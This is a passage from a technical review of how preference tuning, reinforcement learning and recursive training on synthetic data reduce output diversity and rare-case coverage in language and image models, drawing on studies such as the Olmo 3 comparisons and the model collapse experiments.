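Their correction divides each reward by the answer's estimated share of the model's output, which cancels the advantage that common answers have. In the ideal case, answers then appear in proportion to their rewards. On three reasoning tasks with many valid solutions, the corrected method recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of the solutions, while the standard algorithm recovered 16%, 32% and 10%. Both methods used KL regularisation.

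These are large gains, but they don't prove that amplification caused the original loss. The correction pushes the model toward a more even distribution, so it would increase variety whatever the cause. It also estimates each answer's share from a small group of samples, 16 in the best setting for one task. Groups that small will usually miss a rare answer, and the correction cannot reward an answer the model has not produced.

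### DPO's pressure on rejected answers

DPO has the same ideal optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but its training loss can push much further. Let m measure how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta m}\big)$$

Only the gap matters, so the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster.

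If the data record that raters split 60:40 on a pair, the gap that minimizes the loss is finite and matches the optimum above. If each pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and β only affects how fast this happens. At β = 0.05, the push on a pair still has more than half its initial strength after the odds have shifted by a factor of 485 million. Stopping training early limits the damage, but training initially pushes down an unusual answer that narrowly lost a comparison as strongly as it does a terrible one.

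*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. This result fits the explanation that pressure on rejected answers reduces diversity, but it fits typicality bias equally well, because DPO also learns from the raters' choices. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to apply the same tuning method to preference data with and without a bias toward typical answers.

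## How much diversity language models lose, and at which training stage

Measuring how much diversity preference tuning removes requires copies of the same model from before and after each training stage. Earlier studies disagreed about which stage causes the largest loss. Karouzos and colleagues cite a storytelling study that found the steepest drop at DPO, a study of creative tasks that attributed the loss to the reward step, and a reasoning study that attributed it to SFT. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of a model's token predictions and on the variety of its finished answers.

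### Three ways to train one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and 12 models that its developers trained from it. The Think models went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and write out their reasoning before they answer. The Instruct models went through the same three stages but answer directly. Six RL-Zero models received only reinforcement learning. On each of 15 tasks, which included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, the researchers drew 16 answers per prompt, removed any written reasoning and compared the final answers.

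The table shows how average embedding distance, a measure of difference in meaning, changed at each stage. The base model's diversity counts as 100%.

| Training line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The effective number of different kinds of answer among the 16 given to a prompt, as measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. Sampling settings cannot explain a drop of this size, because lowering the base model's temperature from its recommended 1.0 to the 0.6 used in the comparison reduced its embedding diversity by only 11% on average.

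In the Think line, almost all of the loss happened before preference tuning. SFT trained these models to imitate solutions from only two teacher models, which left little diversity for DPO to remove. The Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources, kept more diversity through SFT and lost much more of it at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data largely determine when diversity is lost, so preference tuning is not the only cause.

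The two lines are not independent, however, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT. Along this path, diversity fell to 38% of the base level after Think's SFT, rose to 62% after Instruct's SFT on broader data, and then fell to 39% after DPO and 34% after reinforcement learning. The rise shows that further supervised training can restore diversity. But the two SFT stages differed in data, answer format and starting model, so comparing them cannot show how much the number of teachers mattered. Both lines also ended at nearly the same level, so broader SFT data may only have postponed the loss.

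Most of the RL-Zero models had barely improved on the base model, which makes the 93% for RL-Zero less encouraging. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. One RL-Zero model that trained longer on code improved from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. Its overall diversity on that test rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439, but the diversity of its correct programs fell from 0.123 to 0.071.

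### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

A model that makes many different mistakes will score well on diversity, and losing those mistakes costs nothing useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all outputs (D_a) and once over the correct ones only (D_c). The share of the loss that reflects narrowing among correct answers is then

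$$\frac{D_c(\text{base})-D_c(\text{tuned})}{D_a(\text{base})-D_a(\text{tuned})}$$

The rest of the diversity loss comes from removing errors. Only the narrowing among correct answers reduces useful coverage, because it may remove a valid method the model would need for an unusual problem. The table applies this formula to the measurements for the base model and the finished Instruct model.

| Task | All outputs, base → Instruct | Correct outputs, base → Instruct | Narrowing among correct answers |
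|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| MBPP (code) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |

Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares for mathematics (57–64%) and IFEval (83%), and a similar one for HumanEval. They report 38% for MBPP, which would make most of the loss harmless, but their own measurements imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. A separate comparison found that correct MBPP programs also became substantially more similar in structure, with the average distance between them falling from 0.93 to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

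The HumanEval figure is the least certain. The diversity of correct outputs can only be calculated for problems that a model solved at least twice, and the base model rarely solved HumanEval problems. The base model's figure therefore covers fewer, probably easier problems than the tuned model's.

Even where most of the loss was genuine narrowing, the base model often had little variety to lose. Its correct answers on GSM8K had 1.7 effective kinds, while the finished models had 1.3 to 1.6 on most of the checkable tasks. Differences in diversity still affect majority voting, in which a program takes the most common of several answers. On the algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its written reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with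 7 for the Think model.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, is closer to the problem of rare cases. The base model gave a correct answer in at least one of 16 attempts on 28.5% of the questions, and the finished Think model did so on 19.3%. Accuracy on the first attempt fell much less, from 10.0% to 8.6%. Most of the correct answers the Think model lost were ones the base model gave only occasionally.

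Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so the same separation can't be made for them. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes value-laden topics, both finished models lost 78% of the base model's diversity. For stories, the effective number of kinds fell from 6.9 to 2.6, although an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine which perspectives had disappeared. They also cite a 2025 paper by Shypula and colleagues in which preference-tuned models were more diverse when only high-quality outputs were counted.

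### Whether base models solve more problems

Less varied answers to each problem don't necessarily mean that a model can solve fewer problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. With 128 attempts on the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version.

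In one experiment by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead. They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Results in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) fit this account. A small model answered 29 GSM8K problems correctly only after reinforcement learning, but the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. The paper also found that longer training can add modest new ability.

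The main objection is that base models may reach the right answer by luck. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a correct answer only if another language model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024.

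Luck probably doesn't explain the coding results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. This suggests that luck doesn't explain most of the GSM8K results either, but the samples were much smaller on AIME, a difficult competition where lucky answers matter more.

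Wen and colleagues also prove that RLVR favours correct reasoning, assuming that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Under that assumption, rewarding right answers makes correct reasoning more likely on average. The proof applies only when some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. It doesn't show that a model keeps several correct methods instead of one, and it doesn't cover solutions so rare that no attempt finds them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RLVR has nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the wider debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches models new skills as unresolved.

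In more recent measurements, the base models catch up only after many attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that samples from the base model except where the two models' top choices differ, at about 4% of positions, where it uses the trained model's top choice.

| Attempts (k) | 4B base | 4B trained | 4B hybrid | 8B base | 8B trained | 8B hybrid |
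|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% | 38.6% | 50.1% | 51.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 57.4% | 58.3% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the 4B model's output less varied. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model produced 3.2. The hybrid, which has to run both models at every step, produced 9.7 and kept most of the gain in accuracy, so the gain did not depend on losing that much variety. At 256 attempts, the 4B hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model was not.

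Learning from a stronger teacher can increase the number of problems a model can solve even as it makes the model's answers more alike. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar case in Olmo 3, where the Think model's SFT stage cut diversity on geometry problems by 46% but raised pass@16 from 50.3% to 59.5%. A fall in diversity alone therefore does not show that a model can solve fewer problems.

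Responses also narrow more on prompts that appeared in training. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model and grouped its responses by the structure of their reasoning. The responses fell into at most two groups for 45% of training prompts and 22% of new prompts. A test that overlaps with the training data could therefore exaggerate the loss of diversity on new problems. In the Olmo 3 study, several benchmarks, including HumanEval and IFEval, overlapped with the training data by 7% to 30%, though the pattern was similar on tests with almost no overlap.

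### Hidden by default or lost altogether

A model may still be able to give an answer it never gives by default. Karouzos and colleagues tried to restore diversity by making the Think models skip their written reasoning. They report that this recovered no diversity and conclude that training had built the loss into the models' weights. Most of their measurements support this, but diversity roughly doubled on the three summarisation tasks. For summaries of forum posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323. The summaries also got worse, beating a reference summary in 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38.2%, so some of the recovered diversity was probably poor writing.

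Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested the distinction directly in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that expressed opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side, then checked the models' default answers and their ability to answer from the other side when told to.

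Early in SFT, the models began to choose the favoured side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side, even on topics absent from the training data. DPO and reinforcement learning had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty made them stronger. Some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words, but eventually they became worse at this too.

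Most of these failures occurred because the model could not tell which answer fit the requested view, rather than because it refused the instruction. Dierking and colleagues then took Llama-3.1 models that almost never followed the instruction and briefly trained them to match answers to views. On new questions, the models' ability to recognize which answer fit a view and their ability to take either side both rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers stayed mostly the same.

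This quick recovery suggests that training had hidden much of the ability without erasing it. The evidence is not conclusive because the matching questions and the instructions used similar wording, so the models may partly have relearned the format. The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas developers of deployed models usually pursue many aims.

A developer who generates training data with neutral prompts gets the narrow default, even when other prompts could recover more variety. Restoring the other side in this experiment also required examples from both sides, so the researchers had to know what was missing. A developer may not know which rare cases are missing.

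### Human answers as the standard

All of these comparisons use a base model as the standard, but a base model's output can be more varied than people's, if only because it makes more mistakes. Cross-model studies suggest that uniformity is widespread. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that tuned models of many families and sizes give very similar outputs. Dierking and colleagues list *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark of humanlike diversity, among the evidence that post-training makes responses less varied. Comparing finished models can show how common the problem is, but not which training stage causes it.

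Some instruction-tuned models give more varied answers than people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared the similarity among a model's answers with the similarity among human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are more uniform than the human ones, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied. On programming problems, the median ratios of four instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Two Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and two Gemma models were less varied. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so mistakes may explain some of the Qwen models' extra variety.

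On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models were too uniform, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. After further SFT on more than about 3,000 human responses, the median for every model on every survey stayed within 10% of the human level. Training on fewer responses sometimes moved models further from that level. One Qwen model started close to it on a survey of US adults and reached a ratio of 2.22 before recovering. These results suggest that SFT can either narrow or widen a model's output, depending on the model and the data.

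A ratio near 1 is weak evidence that a model gives rare answers as often as people do. Skobelev and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's and people's chances of giving the same answer twice is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. That divergence can be small even when a rare answer has almost vanished. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 gives an answer, and the model gives it 100 times less often while the other answers keep their relative frequencies. The divergence is then only about 0.0036, and the ratio changes by about 0.2%.

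## What repeated training on steered output does to the tails

The losses described so far come from steering a model once. Developers also train new models on the output of older ones, and if that output is steered, each round can narrow the distribution further. Model collapse, the degradation that builds up over several generations of this training, can happen even without steering because every training set is finite.

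### How chance removes a rare case

Suppose a simple generator produces each kind of output exactly as often as it appeared in the training data. A case has a natural frequency of 1 in 1,000, and each generation trains on 1,000 samples from the one before. The first training set contains one example on average but has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the first model never produces the case, and no later model trained only on this line of output can recover it. Otherwise, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next generation. The chance that the case has disappeared is 53% after two generations and 73% after five.

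The average frequency of a rare case across many training runs doesn't change, because the case becomes more common by chance in a few runs, which offsets its decline in others. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for studying a single run, since developers of large language models cannot afford to average over many.

Larger training sets reduce the risk of losing the rare case, but steering can cancel the benefit. With 10,000 samples per generation, the chance of losing it within five generations falls to 4%. If developers also filter each generation's output, and the case passes a third as often as everything else, the chance rises to 97%.

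Diversity measures can miss such a loss. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analysed the same process for a language model's next-word probabilities. Let S_m be the expected chance that two draws from generation m are the same, and n the number of samples per generation. They proved that

$$1-S_m = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^m (1-S_0)$$

The left side is a simple measure of diversity. With n = 1,000, it falls by only 0.5% over five generations, even though the case above disappears in 73% of runs. If the loop continues long enough, only one output remains.

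### The original experiment

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon "model collapse" and divided it into two phases. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Finite samples are the main cause, but errors also build up when a model is too simple for its data or when training doesn't find the best fit.

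The main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The researchers trained it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it continue every 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own. They trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, and so on for nine generations.

The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34 on real test articles (lower means better prediction). Training on generated text alone raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When each successive model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

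Later generations of the model produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The output distribution still had a tail, but much of it was accumulated errors rather than rare facts about the world.

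In this experiment, Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Beam search favours typical text, much as steering does, so some of the narrowing may come from beam search rather than from finite samples.

### Adding steering to the loop

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, varied the steering deliberately. Their sampling bias λ is 1 for unsteered output and approaches 0 as sampling concentrates on the most typical outputs. For diffusion models with classifier-free guidance, λ = 1/(1 + w) = 1/γ.

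Researchers trained StyleGAN2, an older type of image generator, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. Each later generation trained on the same number of images, all generated by the model before it. Without steering, precision and recall both fell. With steering set at λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for digits, precision rose, but recall fell faster than it did without steering.

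Without steering, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. At λ = 0.8 they still looked realistic, but the images of each digit had clustered around a single version, and recall was zero. A developer inspecting individual images would notice the unsteered collapse but could easily miss the steered one. The guidance was also weak by ordinary standards, since λ = 0.8 corresponds to γ = 1.25, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 defaults to γ = 7.5, or a λ of about 0.13.

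Alemohammad and colleagues also analysed a Gaussian version of the loop. Each generation draws samples from the previous Gaussian with its variance multiplied by λ, then estimates a new mean and variance from them. The variance estimate is correct on average, so the expected variance after t generations is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \lambda^t\,\sigma_0^2$$

At λ = 0.8, about 33% of the original variance remains after five generations, which means the standard deviation has shrunk by less than half. In a Gaussian with that variance, the probability of an event more than three original standard deviations from the mean falls from 0.27% to about 1.6 in 10 million, a factor of about 17,000.

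Chance has a much smaller effect. Without steering, the expected variance stays constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks by about 0.1% per generation in one dimension with 1,000 samples. One generation at λ = 0.8 narrows the distribution about as much as 220 unsteered ones. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the loss in a real image generator, because λ multiplies a variance in the Gaussian case and has a different meaning in a diffusion model.

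### Adding real data

Most developers can add real data to the loop. The Gaussian calculation extends to this case if the samples are large enough for sampling error to be negligible. In the table, λ is again 0.8. The last row describes a pool that starts with real data and adds an equal amount of steered output in each generation.

| Training data for each generation | Variance left after five generations | Probability beyond three original standard deviations |
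|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 33% | 0.000016% |
| 10% real, 90% previous model's output | 48% | 0.0015% |
| 50% real, 50% previous model's output | 84% | 0.10% |
| Real data plus all earlier output | 74% | 0.05% |

With a constant share of real data, the narrowing eventually stops. The variance settles at 36% of its original value when the share is 10%, and at 83% when the share is 50%. With the growing pool, the narrowing slows but never stops, because real data make up a shrinking share of the total. After 100 generations, 43% of the original variance remains.

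The single Gaussian somewhat overstates the loss of tail events. A training set that is half real data contains these events at no less than half their natural frequency, and a more flexible model could learn to reproduce them.

Alemohammad and colleagues tested two ways of adding real images. When every generation trained on the whole original set as well as generated images, quality and diversity still declined, but more slowly. Steering again preserved precision but reduced recall. When each generation received new real data instead, the loop settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on λ, but not on the quality of the first model. New data can also supply a rare case missing from the original set.

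When the training loop included new real data, synthetic data sometimes helped because it carried information from earlier real samples. In the Gaussian simulations, unsteered output always seemed to help, but steered output helped only up to a certain amount, which was smaller when steering was stronger. When 10% of the data were real, larger data sets eventually stopped improving the model even under mild steering, because more samples reduce random error but don't correct a bias that every steered sample shares.

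*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a diffusion loop stayed stable when 90% of each training set was fresh real data.

### Whether developers replace their data

The most alarming results come from loops in which each generation's output replaces all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that real and synthetic data accumulate in practice. They trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Test loss rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

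They also sampled stories at a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely words much as steering does. This sped up the decline when new stories replaced the earlier data, but adding them to the earlier data still prevented it. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories using kindergarten vocabulary, so the stories probably contained few unusual cases to lose.

A simple linear model explains the difference. When each data set replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i of the training pool, so its random error shifts the fitted model only 1/i as much and adds 1/i² of the first model's squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the average squared error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's.

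This proof concerns average error from random noise and doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive. In another experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, image models trained on an accumulating set of face images continued to produce major variations such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Their test loss also rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old. Accumulation has limits even for average error. It prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026).

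Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this reassurance in *Strong Model Collapse*. They proved that, for a family of regression models, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. Their proof covers mixtures of real and synthetic data, but it assumes that the synthetic data differ systematically from the real data and remain a constant share of the training set as it grows.

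The size of the effect makes the result less dramatic than it sounds. With plenty of data, the extra error in their simplest model is approximately

$$\zeta \approx p_2^2\,\operatorname{tr}\Delta$$

where p₂ is the synthetic share and tr Δ measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real relationship. At a share of 1%, the extra error is one ten-thousandth of its value for purely synthetic data. More data stop helping only when the remaining error has fallen to about that level. This, too, is a result about average error and says little about tails.

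### What counts as collapse

Part of the dispute is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require average loss to grow without limit, some count any increase, and others refer to lost variety or the disappearance of real tail data. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a face generator's FID doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this result collapse because the model had become worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered it evidence against collapse because the decline had stopped.

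Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that average loss is unlikely to rise catastrophically under realistic conditions but that some real tail data will be lost, though they could not say how much or how quickly. They also note that the difference between replacing and accumulating data had been shown only for average loss.

Their estimate of how long collapse takes has the same limitation. In the simple generator described above, the number of generations before only one output remains is proportional to the number of samples. They calculate that, with the amount of text now available, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But a rare case can vanish much sooner. If a training set is expected to contain one example of it, the chance of losing it within five generations is about 73%, regardless of the set's size. *SynthSentry* (2026) also cites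 theoretical work in which synthetic data cut off the tail instead of thinning it evenly.

### Large tests with synthetic text

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) worked at a more realistic scale, training more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text. The text included web text, web text that another model had rephrased, and newly generated textbook chapters.

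Rephrased text caused no collapse. A mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Models trained only on textbook-style text had notably higher loss, and a mixture of 67% textbooks and 33% web text also did worse than web text alone. A mixture with 33% textbooks overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

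Rephrasing probably helps because each rephrased document keeps information from a real one, including unusual content. The generated textbook chapters started from much less, such as a few keywords, and the model supplied the rest. Kang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

The study covered only one generation, and its main measure was average loss over a range of test texts. Some words that were common in the tests but rare or absent in training raised the loss, and no training set covered all of them. The web text had the widest vocabulary but did not give the best results.

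### A rare class that seems to survive

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained generators on small pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rare class. Each of six rounds used 128 images, some real and some from the previous model. A classifier counted all the bags and, separately, the typical ones, meaning those it scored at least as high as the median real bag.

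In one example, more than a fifth of the images still counted as bags after six rounds of training, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Counting the outputs that a classifier assigns to a named case is usually a good way to check coverage, but it can mislead if the classifier accepts poor or borderline examples.

The table shows how often typical bags fell below half their original share when bags made up 20% of the real data. In two settings, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the generator's internal codes before reusing its images.

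| Real images among the 128 | Noise added | Runs with this loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% |

More real data helped, but even a majority of real images gave limited protection when the generated ones were distorted. The noise turned some shirts into images that the classifier accepted as bags and made real-looking bags less typical. The experiment used noise rather than steering and trained on only 128 images, so these rates are weak evidence about large models.

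### Selecting what the next model learns from

When models are trained on earlier models' outputs, people often choose which outputs to publish or keep, and this selection steers each new generation. Damien Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a loop drifts toward whatever the curator prefers. The effects add up: if each model learns the selected data perfectly, t generations of selection at strength k tilt the original distribution with strength kt. A group that starts at 1% and passes selection a third as often as other outputs falls to about 0.004% after five rounds. Adding unselected real data limits the loss. The group's share settles at about 0.14% if 10% of each training set is such data, and at about 0.6% if half is.

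Selection can also bring useful information into repeated training. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) gives the example of a verifier, a person or program that checks synthetic data before training. A verifier that rejects wrong answers can stop errors from accumulating as they did in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues.

But checking solutions for correctness does not protect coverage of rare problems. Suppose 1% of problems are of a rare kind, and a model solves 10% of these and 90% of the others. If developers keep only correct solutions, the rare kind makes up 0.11% of the next training set. They could compensate by generating more attempts at the rare problems, but they would first have to recognise those problems as a group. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites 2026 evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse.

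Selecting for diversity is an obvious alternative, but the evidence so far is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which selection by entropy, a measure of how spread out the data are, affected whether models kept producing new images or began to memorise their training data. They also cite a study in which filtering samples against local reference data mainly removed cases that were rare in the data as a whole. Such filtering can discard valid rare cases because they look like errors beside their nearest neighbours.

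### Models that train on one another

Most of these experiments follow a single line of models, but in practice models learn from the output of many others. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied networks in which each model trains on its own real data and on output from other models in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*. They define diversity as how much the models' average outputs differ from one another, which is not the same as coverage of the tails.

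For networks in which influence runs equally in both directions, they proved that

$$D_{\text{out}} \le \frac{D_{\text{data}}}{(1+a\mu_2)^2}$$

where D_data and D_out are the variances between the models' real data and between their outputs, a is the weight of synthetic data relative to real data, and μ₂ measures how closely connected the network is. The formula assumes that each model reproduces its training mixture faithfully. If half of every training set is synthetic and comes equally from all the models, both a and μ₂ are 1, and at most a quarter of the original variance between models remains.

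Wei and colleagues tested this with four image generators, three of which had real pictures of only two or three of the ten classes. More synthetic data and denser connections generally made the models more alike. Isolated models were an exception because, as they became unstable, their outputs drifted apart. This increased diversity without adding anything useful.

Models can become more alike and still cover more cases. Suppose four models share data in the way just described, and a rare case makes up 1% of one model's real data but is absent from the others'. Under ideal conditions without steering, the case settles at about 0.63% of the first model's output and 0.13% of each of the others'. The first model produces it less often, but three more models can now produce it. This benefit disappears if every model filters out the case before sharing its output.

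*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that differences between models can slow the narrowing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, in a wide range of settings, a model collapses if it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model without a stable source. A model can even train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model supplying that data learns only from stable sources.

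## Whether narrow training makes models and agents fail in unfamiliar situations

A trained system can be narrow in its outputs or in the situations it was trained on. A chatbot that gives almost the same answer every time someone asks a given question has narrow outputs, but it may still answer very unusual questions well. A delivery robot that has practised only in dry weather has no experience of ice, so it may slip on the first patch even if it knows dozens of ways to move.

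When one model trains on another's output, narrow outputs from the first become narrow training situations for the second. An agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, can also narrow its own training by acting in less varied ways, because its actions partly determine which situations it meets. But a model with less varied outputs does not necessarily cope worse with new inputs, and an early study that measured both found that the less varied model coped better.

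### A less varied model that did better on new inputs

Kirk and colleagues compared three ways of steering Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA language model: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RLHF starting from the SFT model, and picking the best of 16 answers from the SFT model.

They used two tasks. For summarisation, they trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons, then tested the models on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they tested models that an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, had trained. The tests covered familiar kinds of instruction, a mixture of public instruction sets called AlpacaEval, and "sequential instructions", which ask for several connected steps in one request. GPT-4 judged whether each answer beat a reference answer. The generalisation gap is the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on unfamiliar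 ones, so a smaller gap is better.

| Unfamiliar test | Ranking by win rate | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF than for SFT |

The RLHF model beat the SFT model on every unfamiliar test, most clearly on the hardest one. But its summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, though their logical diversity hardly differed from the SFT model's. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, yet its summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's. The reward model alone therefore cannot explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike.

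This is a counterexample to the idea that models with narrower output handle new inputs worse, but the headline finding combines results from different tasks. Diversity fell in summarisation, where all three methods had similar generalisation gaps. The large advantage in generalisation appeared in instruction following, where initial tests found no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their diversity measures don't work well on long answers, so they may have missed a loss of diversity in this task.

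Using GPT-4 as the judge is another weakness. In a check on 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, while human labellers preferred each 30% of the time. The disagreement was reversed on 25 Reddit posts, where GPT-4 scored both models at 40% and people scored RLHF at 48% and SFT at 40%. These samples are too small to overturn the main result, but they leave some doubt about whether people would also find RLHF better on news articles.

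Further experiments with OPT, an older family of models, gave some support. Kirk and colleagues divided the Reddit posts by length, sentiment or whether they concerned relationships, then trained on one part and tested on the other. At the largest model size, best-of-16 again beat RLHF, and RLHF beat SFT, on all three divisions, though here the scores came from a reward model.

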